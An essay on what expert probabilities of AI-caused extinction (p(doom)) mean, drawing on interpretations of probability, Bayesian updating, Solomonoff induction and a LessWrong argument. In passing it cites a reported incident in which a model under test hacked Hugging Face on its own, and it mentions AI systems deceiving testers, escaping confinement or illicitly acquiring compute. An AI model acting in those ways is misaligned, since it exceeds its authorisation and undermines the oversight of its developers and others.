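# Expert Probabilities for Rare Catastrophes: Limited Forecasters, Ideal Predictors and the Case of Advanced AI

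## What a probability of an unprecedented catastrophe means

Scientists, officials and forecasters sometimes put a probability on a disaster that has never happened, such as a pandemic that ends civilisation or the extinction of humanity through advanced artificial intelligence. Because there are no past cases to count, the number has to come from judgement. People who work on AI do this often enough that the number has a nickname, p(doom). *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Philosophers have long argued over what such a probability means, while statisticians and psychologists have worked on how to obtain one and how to check it.

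The practice came to wide notice in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives in a post that drew over 110 million views (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), backed Coxon. He wrote that AI could kill all humans, and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). The BBC then asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on machine learning, about the figure. He replied that "nobody knows how to estimate it" but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" (transcript in NDTV Profit, *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*).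 He said it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1% (NDTV, *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*).

Hinton's answers seem to contradict each other, because if nobody can estimate the risk, it is unclear why 10% is reasonable and 1% foolish. On CNN in August he called all such probabilities a "wild guess". By October he was saying that he had not been predicting anything and had given a number to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report on his interview with the Guardian. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had put the chance of AI destroying the world by 2030 at 0%, and answered that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific", as Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026) reports. Shendruk (2026) calls the figure "a hunch with a percent sign"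 in *Stop trusting the extinction math*.

Whether a probability of an unprecedented catastrophe means anything depends on what a probability is. The critics are right that nobody measured it the way a thermometer measures temperature, but that alone does not make it meaningless.

### Frequency, chance and credence

One old answer is that probability is frequency, the share of cases in which a kind of event happens. This works well for insurance and aviation, which have many cases and good records, but badly for single events. As Alan Hájek points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), a coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias, and a coin never tossed has no frequency at all. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. Human extinction is a clear example. Its frequency so far is zero,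 and if it happened, nobody would be left to record it.

A frequentist might use the frequency of catastrophe in similar cases, but the answer then depends on which cases count as similar. Hájek gives the example of his own probability of living to 80, which differs according to whether he counts himself among males, non-smokers or philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname. Superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the sharpest human minds, could be classed with past general-purpose inventions, nearly all of which humanity survived comfortably, or with encounters between a species and a more capable one, which have often gone badly for the less capable. Other frequentists define probability as the limit the frequency would approach in an endless run of trials. For an AI catastrophe, that would mean endless reruns of the coming decade, and nobody can say what each rerun should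 hold fixed. Richard von Mises, who held a strict version of this view, concluded that the "probability of death" of one particular person has no meaning.

Chance is a probability that belongs to the world, whatever anyone believes. A radium atom had a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year even before there were physicists. Single events can have chances too. A lone atom has one, and some cosmologists regard it as a matter of chance whether our universe is open or closed. So an AI catastrophe could have a chance even though it would be a one-off. But physicists can calculate the atom's chance from a theory, and there is no comparable theory of what superintelligent systems would do. If the 10% were a report of a chance, Hubinger would have no way to determine it.

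That leaves credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A credence requires only a person and a claim, so it applies to an event with no track record as directly as to a coin toss. Hubinger's wording, "I personally think", is how someone would state a credence. Hinton's answers are also consistent with each other on this reading. Nobody has a method for calculating the chance of extinction, but a person can still hold a degree of belief about it and think that some degrees of belief fit what we know better than others.

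Some writers go further and hold that nearly all probabilities are of this sort. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, in *Why probability probably doesn't exist (but it is useful to act like it does)* (2025), argues that a numerical probability, even in a weather forecast, is constructed from judgements and often doubtful assumptions, and in most circumstances does not even estimate a true underlying quantity. The remark that probability does not exist comes from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "Probability Does Not Exist"*, objects that people keep misreading it, and that de Finetti denied only that probability is an objective property of things. This dispute need not be settled here, because even those who believe in objective chances agree that Hubinger did not measure one.

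### What a credence must obey

Even if a credence is only somebody's degree of belief, there are constraints on what it can be, though the most widely accepted ones are weak. The standard rules, due to the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, are that no probability is below 0, that a certainty has probability 1, and that when two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Philosophers call credences that obey these rules coherent. The rules imply that the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1, and that a narrower claim can never be more probable than a broader one that contains it. For example, someone who gives 10% to extinction by 2036 must give at least 10% to extinction by 2046.

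The classic argument for the rules treats a credence as a price. If your credence in a claim is 0.6, you regard 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a person who breaks the rules by having a credence of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its denial. That person will pay 51 cents for a ticket on each, $1.02 in all, but exactly one ticket will pay a dollar, so they are certain to lose two cents. Coherent credences, which follow the rules, never expose their holder to a sure loss of this kind.

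Someone who won a bet on the end of the world could not spend the winnings. Hájek mentions a man in Britain who bet that the world would end during the solar eclipse of August 1999 and stood to win a million pounds. Defenders of the betting argument reply that what matters is the price one regards as fair, whether or not one ever places the bet. Another argument for coherence does not involve money. The philosopher James M. Joyce proved, for a wide class of measures of accuracy, that for any incoherent set of credences some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever happens. Suppose exactly one of two claims is true, and inaccuracy is measured by squared distance from the truth. Credences of 0.51 and 0.51 then score 0.49² + 0.51² = 0.5002 whichever claim is true, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.5, so the coherent pair is slightly more accurate in either case.

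Coherence is little help in judging a p(doom), because its rules govern only how a person's credences fit together. Scribner records figures as high as the 99.99% of the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, which is as coherent as Hubinger's or Huang's. The rules do help identify faulty public comparisons. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* presents Hinton's 10%, Hubinger's figure, and a 10–25% range from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "different numbers on the same claim". But Amodei's range is for a catastrophe to civilisation, which is a broader claim than everyone dying, so he could hold it and agree exactly with Hubinger about extinction, or think extinction much less likely than Hubinger does. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2023 estimates show how much the wording matters. He gave 20% to most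 humans dying within ten years of the building of powerful AI, and 46% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future by then.

A single figure can also hide what it assumes about human choices. This is a complaint in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page that accompanies the book of that name by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The rules make the point exact. Write D for the disaster and S for a decision by governments to slow AI development down. Then

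P(D) = P(D | S) × P(S) + P(D | not S) × P(not S),

where the upright bar means "given". Suppose two people both think a slowdown as likely as not. One puts the risk at 10% with or without it. The other puts it at 1% with a slowdown and 19% without, which gives 0.005 + 0.095, again 10%. They would announce the same p(doom) and disagree completely about whether a slowdown is worth having.

A further rule governs change of mind. On learning some evidence E and nothing more, a person should move the credence in a hypothesis H to its probability given E, which Bayes' rule supplies:

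P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Let H be the claim that people will lose control of advanced AI within a decade, and E the incident of July 2026 in which a model that OpenAI was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, on its own. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone starts with a 10% credence in H and thinks such an incident was 60% likely by now if H is true and 20% likely if it is false. Then P(E) = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.24, and the new credence in H is 0.06 / 0.24, or 25%. Someone who starts at 1% and uses the same likelihoods ends at about 2.9%. Both have reasoned correctly, and they still disagree widely because their starting credences, or priors, were far apart. For events without a track record, the final credence depends heavily on the prior.

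Someone who starts at exactly 0% stays there whatever happens, because updating on evidence multiplies the starting probability, and zero times anything is zero. For this reason, some philosophers think a rational person must give every real possibility at least a little probability. If Huang meant his 0% literally, no incident could raise it. He more likely meant a very small number, and it would be useful to know how small.

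### Ignorance and randomness

A 10% probability of disaster may express ignorance about something already settled, or uncertainty that no further information could remove. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* illustrates the first with a coin that someone has already flipped and slapped against a wrist. The coin now shows either heads or tails, and the 50% describes the ignorance of a person who has not looked. On the usual view of physics, whether an atom will decay tomorrow is uncertain in the second way.

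Axios notes that inside an AI laboratory a 10% p(doom) can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty", whereas almost nobody would accept such odds from an aircraft. Suppose one airliner has a fault that causes a crash at random on one flight in ten. Another has a new wing that is either sound or so badly designed that every flight will crash, and its engineers think there is a 10% chance that the design is bad. The first flight of either airliner has a 10% chance of crashing. After a safe landing, the chance of a crash on the next flight is still 10% with the random fault but zero with the new wing. Over a hundred flights, the random fault would cause about ten crashes, while the new wing would cause either none or a hundred.

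Hubinger's 10% seems to reflect mostly uncertainty about a fact, as when engineers don't know whether a new aircraft's wing will hold. He thinks present chatbots pose a low risk of extinction, but he worries about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves. Whether developers could control such a system depends largely on their methods, and research could in principle settle the question. That is a reason to do the research before building the system, but calling the 10% mere uncertainty does not make the risk smaller for the people exposed to it. Nor could people learn from the first failure, since, as Hinton told the Guardian, humanity would get no second chance.

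Ignorance alone does not determine a probability. Under the principle of indifference, an old rule named by the economist John Maynard Keynes, a person with no reason to favour any of several possibilities should treat them as equally probable. But the result depends on how the possibilities are listed. If the list is "extinction" and "no extinction", each gets a half. If it is "extinction", "a lesser disaster" and "no disaster", extinction gets a third. Hinton has a better argument against 1%. Giving disaster a 1% probability means being 99% confident that it will not happen, and since people have never made beings that may be smarter than themselves, it is hard to see what could justify so much confidence. I think this is a fair argument against very low probabilities and, by the same reasoning, against very high ones. It does not favour 10% over 5% or 40%, which is presumably why Hinton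 told NDTV that his usual 10–20% was more of a "gut feeling" than a scientific estimate (NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*).

People can also be uncertain about what follows from things they already know, which philosophers call logical uncertainty. Most people do not know the billionth digit of pi, for example, because they have not computed it. The digit is not random, and they need no more evidence, since the definition of pi determines it. A good part of the uncertainty about AI may be of this type, because researchers hold many relevant facts whose consequences nobody has worked out.

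### Computed, believed and stated

Public debate confuses three different numbers. The first is the probability an ideal predictor would compute. An ideal predictor is an imagined reasoner with no limits on computation, though philosophers disagree about how much evidence it has and which prior it starts from. It would have no logical uncertainty, but it might not know the future, so its probability of an AI catastrophe could be between 0 and 1. This probability is close to what the philosopher Timothy Williamson calls evidential probability, the degree to which present evidence supports a hypothesis regardless of what anyone believes, although Williamson denies that evidential probability can be defined as the credence of a perfectly rational person.

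A probability can also be the credence of a limited forecaster, a real person, group or AI system that reasons with finite time, memory and computing power. Such a credence may be a range rather than a single number. Jan Leike, who also works on alignment at Anthropic, accepted in 2023 a range of "more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent", and in 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, offered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Someone with such a credence would buy a betting ticket only at a low price and sell it only at a high one, with no single fair price in between.

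The number a forecaster states can differ from their credence. Hubinger's ">10%" is a lower bound, which fits a credence of 11% as well as one of 60%. In 2024 Hinton said that he actually thought the risk of an existential threat was more than 50%, but that he gave 10 to 20% to take account of the opinions of everybody he knew, since others thought the risk was lower. His "actually" suggests that his belief stayed the same and only the public number moved, though one could also read this as an ordinary change of credence, since it is often sensible to move towards the views of informed colleagues. Two years later he described the purpose of the number as a warning, which is different from reporting a belief.

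Objections to p(doom) therefore differ in what they dispute. Huang's complaint that no research supports the figure is about the gap between a forecaster's belief and the probability an ideal predictor would assign given the evidence. The suspicion that researchers overstate their numbers to raise an alarm, or understate them to sound respectable, is about the gap between what they believe and what they say, and one could confirm it without knowing anything about AI.

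## What an ideal predictor would compute, and whether two would agree

Criticizing a p(doom) for differing from the true probability given the evidence assumes that such a probability exists. People usually define it as the number an ideal predictor would compute, but they have at least four different predictors in mind, and the four would give different answers about AI.

### Four ideals

The oldest conception of an ideal predictor comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect that knows the position and motion of every particle and every law of nature. If physics is deterministic, this intellect would assign a probability of 0 or 1 to AI killing everyone by 2036. If quantum events are random, its probability could fall in between, but only to the extent that humanity's survival depends on them. If the designs that engineers are likely to build already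 settle the outcome, the probability would be very close to 0 or 1.

A second ideal predictor has only the evidence we have but works out everything that follows from it. This logically omniscient Bayesian knows what any published program would do on any input, but not what our evidence doesn't settle, such as who will govern the United States in 2035. Its probability of catastrophe would depend on its prior.

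Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is an attempt to supply that prior. It uses the same evidence and considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions.

The last ideal is the best forecast that a given computing budget allows. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) contains a small working example, in which language models are compared with a reference predictor built by running short programs for a limited number of steps. Programs that did not finish within that limit held 6.2% of the prior weight, and the unfinished share rose from 0% for the shortest programs to 24% for the longest, those of length 13. Some of these programs would never finish, but others might with more steps, so a bigger budget could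 change the reference's predictions.

The four predictors can give very different answers to the same question. Suppose a developer will train an AI system tomorrow by a method it has published in full, except for a starting number that the computer will take from its clock. Of the possible starting numbers, 7% lead to a dangerous system. Laplace's intellect knows what the clock will show and answers 0 or 1. The all-knowing Bayesian works out the result for every starting number and, if it treats them as equally likely, answers 7%. Solomonoff induction would probably give something near 7%, with slightly more weight on the results of numbers with short descriptions, such as one million. A predictor that can do only 20 trial runs might see two dangerous systems and, using Laplace's rule of adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, answer 3/22, or about 14%. None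 of them has made a mistake, so "the true probability" of a dangerous system could mean any of these answers.

Only the all-knowing Bayesian and Solomonoff induction take in exactly our evidence and make full use of it. Laplace's intellect has information nobody could collect, and the predictor on a budget has to leave some of our evidence unexamined. So a critic who thinks the evidence does not support Hubinger's figure must have one of the two evidence-sharing ideals in mind. (Whether a person with limited time should try to copy either of them is a separate matter.)

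### Solomonoff induction and the choice of language

Solomonoff induction treats all prediction as guessing the next digit of a string of 0s and 1s that encodes everything observed so far. It needs a universal Turing machine, which is a simple computer that can run any program. Imagine feeding this machine a program written by tossing a coin for each digit. The chance of producing a particular program of length ℓ is 2^−ℓ. The prior probability of a string x is then the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

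λ(x) = sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over the programs p that make the machine print x,

where each p stops at the digit that completes x. The predicted probability that the next digit is a 1 is λ(x1) / λ(x). Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the example of a string of ten zeros. A program that prints zeros for ever is very short, and one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones needs a counter as well. If the counter costs six extra digits, the all-zeros program starts with 2^6, or 64, times the weight. Both programs fit the ten zeros perfectly, so the evidence leaves the 64 to 1 as it was.

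To forecast an AI catastrophe, one would encode everything humanity has recorded and ask how much of the weight belongs to programs that continue the record with the catastrophe. The probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 can add up to less than one, because some programs print part of a string and then nothing more. Some writers have interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the universe ends at that point. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, doubts this because one could just as well represent such an ending with ordinary data.

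Solomonoff induction appeals to people because it comes with a guarantee about its errors. Suppose a predictor loses log2(1/q) bits whenever something happens to which it gave probability q, so that it loses one bit at 50% and two at 25%. However long the sequence, Solomonoff induction's total loss can exceed that of any computable predictor by no more than a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of that predictor's description. But no computer can carry out the method. Sterkenburg traces the reason to a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can generate a binary sequence in which each digit is the one the predictor rated less likely. The predictor then never gives the right digit more than 50%. So a predictor that eventually learns every computable pattern cannot itself be computable.

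The length of a program also depends on the machine that runs it, much as the length of a recipe depends on whether the reader already knows how to make a white sauce. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. Suppose a translator program c bits long lets machine U run any program for machine V. Whatever V can print from a program of some length, U can print from a program c bits longer, so for every string x

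λ_U(x) ≥ 2^−c × λ_V(x).

If c-bit programs translate between two universal machines in both directions, the machines' universal priors differ by at most a factor of 2^c on any string. With c = 10, the factor is 1,024.

This limit only weakly constrains the probability of a catastrophe. A credence of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 1,024 raises the probability to 99.1%, and dividing them by 1,024 lowers it to about 0.01%. The theorem permits an even larger gap, because one machine can give the catastrophe more weight than the other does and its absence less, which could move the odds by 1,024 × 1,024, or about a million. The factor of 1,024 comes from a translator of only ten bits, little more than a computer uses to store one typed letter. A translator between two real programming languages takes hundreds or thousands of bits.

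These are upper limits on disagreement, and two sensible machines might differ much less, but nobody has a good definition of a sensible machine. Neth contrasts a "natural" machine with a "gruesome" one, whose built-in operations make the program for ten zeros followed by ones shorter than the program for all zeros. A forecaster who used the gruesome machine would expect a 1 after the ten zeros and could cite the same theory in support. The choice of machine also affects which actions count as optimal. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a 2015 result by Marcus Hutter and Jan Leike that any policy in any environment can count as optimal on some machine.

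Defenders reasonably reply that we never start from ten zeros. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the choice of machine matters only for short strings, and that a forecaster can put all of existing science in front of the string of interest, making it long enough that the choice hardly affects the prediction. This removes most of the worry about sunrises and emeralds, but it is less reassuring about a catastrophe. Sterkenburg points out that if the data are fixed first and the machines chosen afterwards, the ratio between the probabilities they give can be anything. Even for two machines fixed in advance, the invariance theorem limits only the total difference between their log losses, and that whole difference can come from one question. If one predictor gives a catastrophe 99% and another gives it 0.1%, the second's log loss is about ten bits higher if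 it happens, which a ten-bit limit just allows. The two could agree about every chemistry experiment and every election and still be this far apart on AI. Putting all of science in front helps only if some of that science bears on the question.

### When shared evidence brings agreement

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the main theorem on when shared evidence removes disagreement. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains it, two people start with different priors P and Q and watch the same stream of data for ever, updating by Bayes' rule. Suppose that anything to which P gives probability zero also has probability zero under Q. Then, with probability 1 according to Q, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero:

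max over events A of |P(A | first n data) − Q(A | first n data)| → 0 as n grows.

If P and Q assign zero probability to exactly the same events, both people can be sure of this. Economists Miller and Sanchirico (1996) describe this condition in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* as a requirement that the two people "agree on what events are possible".

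Opinions can merge quickly when the data repeat. Suppose a coin is either fair or biased to land heads three times in four. One person puts the probability of bias at 90% and another puts it at 1%. Each head multiplies the odds on bias by 1.5 and each tail halves them, so 75 heads in 100 tosses multiply the odds by about 480,000. The first person ends up practically certain that the coin is biased, and the second ends up at 99.98%.

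The theorem is much less useful for a single unprecedented event, because it describes the limit of an endless stream of observations and sets no deadline for agreement. Two people who disagree about the card in a sealed envelope will agree once someone opens it, which satisfies the theorem even though their opinions did not change beforehand. Similarly, two forecasters may not agree about an AI catastrophe by 2036 until that year arrives, and if the outcome is human extinction, they will not be alive to agree.

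The condition about possibilities can fail too. All Solomonoff priors meet it, since each gives some probability to everything a program can produce, but human forecasters may not. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the main weakness of current frontier AI risk analysis is that analysts cannot complete the list of possible large-scale harms, many of which nobody has anticipated. A forecaster can reserve some probability for "something else", but this does not determine what evidence would raise that probability.

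More imagination would not entirely solve this. Putnam argued that every computable prior gives probability zero to some sequence that a program could generate, and different priors may exclude different sequences. Neth concludes that two computable approximations to Solomonoff induction need not converge. If one allows for something the other excludes, it must give some probability to the same evidence driving them towards complete disagreement. Neth therefore thinks a defender of Solomonoff induction can promise either eventual agreement or a method someone could use, but not both. Of the four ideals, this affects the budgeted predictor most, because two excellent forecasts made within the same budget might differ for ever.

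### The argument that these probabilities are non-canonical

A 2026 post on LessWrong, an internet forum devoted to reasoning and AI risk, applies this mathematics directly to p(doom). The argument of *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* goes roughly like this:

1. A probability is canonical if it is stable across reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence.
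2. A framework works like a programming language, because it determines which hypotheses have short descriptions and therefore high priors.
3. Rival frameworks for AI fit everything observed so far about equally well, so the evidence leaves the prior odds between them almost unchanged.
4. Changing the framework changes the weight of whole families of scenarios, so averaging over many scenarios does not remove the difference.
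5. Future evidence will not reliably close the gap, because rival frameworks often interpret the same event in opposite ways.
6. Therefore the probability of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, and a precise figure mostly reflects the forecaster's framework.

An asteroid large enough to end civilisation would be unprecedented in human history, but everyone uses the same orbital mechanics, and each night's observations push all estimates towards the same number. For AI, by contrast, the post has two frameworks, drawn loosely from Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom had compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die anyway. Yudkowsky answered with a mocking parable about an asteroid that people welcome because it promises immortality. A story in which an AI deceives its makers is short in a language made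 for Yudkowsky's ideas, while a story in which institutions adapt might be short in one made for Bostrom's. The post uses the two men as illustrations and does not claim to speak for them.

A numerical example helps in judging the fourth premise. Suppose a family of high-risk scenarios implies a 90% chance of disaster and a family of low-risk scenarios implies 1%. If w is the weight on the high-risk family, the overall probability is 0.9w + 0.01(1 − w). If the high-risk family is ten bits simpler in one framework, it gets 1,024 times the weight of the other family, so w is 99.9% and the overall probability is 89.9%. If the low-risk family is ten bits simpler in another framework, w is 0.1% and the overall probability is 1.1%. Adding moderate scenarios would bring these two probabilities close together only if those scenarios carried most of the weight in both frameworks, which the post doubts.

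The post calls its fifth premise differential screening and illustrates it with an AI model that finds many zero-day exploits, which are ways to attack software through flaws unknown to its makers. Under the first framework, this is evidence that abilities are outrunning control, so the risk goes up. Under the second, it is a warning that alerts regulators, so the risk goes down. The gap between the frameworks then follows a random walk, widening or narrowing with each new piece of evidence. Suppose it starts at ten bits and changes by a tenth of a bit each time. If all the evidence narrows the gap, agreement takes 100 pieces. If 45% of the evidence widens it, agreement takes 1,000 pieces on average, and at 49% it takes 5,000. At 50% or more, the expected number is infinite.

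Some writers define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Nobody can confirm that a loss is permanent by watching for a finite time, because recovery might always come later, so any procedure that sorts simulated futures into doomed and not doomed must misclassify some. This argument seems right, but it does not apply to questions with a deadline, such as whether everyone will be dead by 2036.

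The third premise is the weakest. It holds roughly over short periods. Someone who expects disaster with 2% probability each year assigns an 82% chance to ten safe years, so ten safe years are only slight evidence against that view. The post claims that even a thousand safe years would leave the priors in place. But on the 2% view, a thousand safe years have a probability of less than one in 500 million, so anyone who held it would have had to abandon it long before then. The premise holds over such long periods only on the view that the danger begins when someone builds superintelligence and that nothing before then provides evidence about it.

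Few people hold such a view. Most arguments about AI risk imply something about how systems will behave before any catastrophe, including whether they deceive testers or break out of their confines. In Section 1's illustration, an incident like OpenAI's hacking model had a 60% probability on one hypothesis and 20% on the other, a ratio of 3. Seven independent pieces of evidence of that strength would multiply the odds by 2,187, more than enough to overcome a ten-bit difference in priors (a factor of 1,024). So the premise depends on whether events since 2023 have the same probabilities under rival frameworks, which can be checked by asking their supporters.

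The fifth premise also has a problem. Two people can react to the same news in opposite ways. Suppose they agree that the exploits cut the risk from 10% to 5% if governments heed warnings and raise it to 20% if they do not. Someone 90% sure that governments will heed them moves to 6.5%, and someone 10% sure moves to 18.5%. But they now disagree about governments, and there is a good deal of history on how governments respond to warnings. The drunkard's walk assumes that a fixed share of the evidence is divisive, which does not follow from Bayes' rule. The post assumes its reasoners perform flawless Solomonoff induction, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem implies that such reasoners expect to agree eventually. A footnote restricts permanent polarisation to reasoners whose priors give zero probability to each other's mechanisms. That fits stubborn people and perhaps computable approximations,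 but not the ideal reasoners the argument is supposed to be about.

A commenter on *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* objected that aliens on a planet no meteor has ever hit would not call their chance of extinction unknowable if they saw a Moon-sized one approaching, because they know physics. The commenter argued that ordinary knowledge of algorithms, economics and politics likewise contains an enormous amount of relevant evidence about AI, and that a reasoner with unlimited patience could simulate a million civilisations building superintelligence and count how many survive. The post's author replied that the aliens agree on the mechanism, whereas the mechanism is in dispute for AI, and that unlimited computing power cannot produce missing data.

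The reply is only half right. A predictor with unlimited computing power still could not work out who will hold office in 2035. But whether a given training method tends to produce deceptive systems follows from the method and the training data, so an ideal predictor could work it out without further observations. It is hard to tell how much of the present disagreement unlimited computing would remove, because that depends on whether the danger lies mainly in the technology or in what people do with it.

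The post recommends that rivals name events that would have to come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing power, and agree beforehand which way each would move their estimates. This is good advice even for someone who rejects the rest of the argument, because it would show whether the evidence is as neutral as the third premise requires.

### Whether the evidence fixes one rational credence

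Epistemologists have a more general version of the same dispute. According to the uniqueness thesis, a body of evidence supports exactly one credence in any claim, so two people with the same evidence and different credences cannot both be fully rational. Permissivists think the evidence sometimes supports more than one. An extreme form of permissivism is common among Bayesians, who hold that rationality requires coherence and updating but places no constraint on the prior. Sterkenburg calls this the "Bayesian establishment view".

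The extreme form is hard to believe in particular cases. *Probabilities are not the right concept*, another LessWrong contribution, considers someone who gives a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. A person with a strange enough prior could hold this view coherently, but nobody would treat it like a preference for vanilla ice cream. The philosopher Roger White has a more general argument for uniqueness. If the evidence permitted either of two opposed opinions, taking a pill that gave you one at random would be as good as thinking the matter through, which seems absurd. Permissivists such as Miriam Schoenfield answer that people reason by the standards they regard as most reliable, and a random pill might leave them with a view that those standards reject.

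This answer seems to defend people who already have a set of standards better than it explains how to get one. But in the case of AI, the defender of uniqueness has the harder job of saying what the one rational credence depends on. Solomonoff's prior was the most ambitious candidate, and it depends on a choice of universal Turing machine that nobody knows how to make. Uniqueness could still be true, because there might be one right answer that no known formula gives, as Williamson's notion of evidential probability allows. But then a critic could not use a formula to show that 10% is wrong.

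Between the extremes, the evidence might rule out some credences without determining a single one. Huang's literal 0% fails because no evidence could correct it, and Yampolskiy's 99.99% requires odds of 9,999 to 1 on a question where informed people dispute the basic mechanism. Credences of 5% and 20% might both be reasonable. If so, a range would represent the evidence more accurately than either figure. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, urges policymakers to express uncertainty in ways that do not require a probability. A person at 5% and a person at 20% would still have to explain to each other which starting assumption separates them, and whether anything they expect to see in the next few years would bear on it.

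## When a limited forecaster's credence may rightly differ from the ideal

Suppose the evidence did fix a single ideal probability that AI will kill everyone by 2036. Hubinger's 10% would almost certainly miss it, since nobody has worked through all the evidence and everything that follows from it. A critic might then argue:

1. There is one number that an ideal predictor would compute from the evidence.
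2. Rationality requires a person to state that number.
3. Anyone who states a different number is therefore making an error.

The argument works for easy questions. If a bag holds three red marbles and seven blue ones, the ideal probability of drawing a red one is 30%, and a person who says 60% has made a mistake. Anyone can do that calculation in a second. A harder test is a question that nobody can answer, even though the answer follows from things everyone knows.

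### A distant digit of pi

Yuan (2016) begins *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* by asking the reader for the 10^100th digit of pi. Most people have no idea and give each of the ten digits a probability of about 1/10.

The critic's first premise is true for pi. The definition of pi settles the digit, so Laplace's intellect and the all-knowing Bayesian would both give the right digit probability 1 and the other nine probability 0. In this respect pi is a better example for the critic than AI, since the two ideals disagree about AI.

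The second premise fails because nobody can do what it requires. The known methods need at least about 10^100 steps, and a machine doing a billion billion steps every second since the Big Bang would have finished only about 4 × 10^35. Giving each digit a probability of 1/10 is more accurate on average than imitating the ideal by picking a digit, say 7, and declaring it certain. If inaccuracy is the squared distance from the truth, added up over the ten digits, the confident guess scores 0 when it is right, which happens one time in ten, and 1² + 1² = 2 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.8. Giving each digit 1/10 always scores 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9.

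The third premise then fails too. A person who assigns 1/10 to every digit knows in advance that the ideal predictor assigns 1/10 to none of them. The person's credence differs from the predictor's by at least ten percentage points for each digit, yet any change to close the gap would be a guess.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) illustrates the same point with a choice between two options. The first pays 1 if the 10^100th binary digit of pi is a 1 and nothing if it is a 0. The second pays 0.6 for certain. The only advice from standard decision theory is to calculate the digit and choose accordingly. A sensible person takes the 0.6, because the first option is worth only 0.5 to someone who cannot predict the digit.

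A bigger computer would help a forecaster calculate pi, but it would not make them an ideal predictor of world events. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain why in *Embedded Agency*, using two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to predict, so she must be smaller than it and cannot store even one complete, detailed hypothesis about it. She therefore has to learn in some way other than Bayesian updating, which starts with a full list of possible worlds and crosses some off. Anyone who forecasts the effects of AI is in Emmy's position.

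### Logical omniscience

The difficulty also affects the rules of coherence. One axiom, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it for sentences, is that every logical truth has probability 1. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates how demanding this is with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every arithmetical truth does. Coherent credences never give a consequence less probability than the thing it follows from, so a perfect Bayesian must then be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, because only someone who knows every consequence of every belief can be fully coherent.

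The betting argument for coherence has the same flaw. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with noticing that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit by knowing one logical fact that the other person does not. If you pay ten cents for a ticket on the 87,653rd digit of pi being a 7, and the seller has looked it up and found another digit, you are certain to lose your ten cents. You would also be certain to lose if you bet on a horse race with someone who had already watched it. In both cases you lose because you know less than the other person, which doesn't show that your reasoning is confused.

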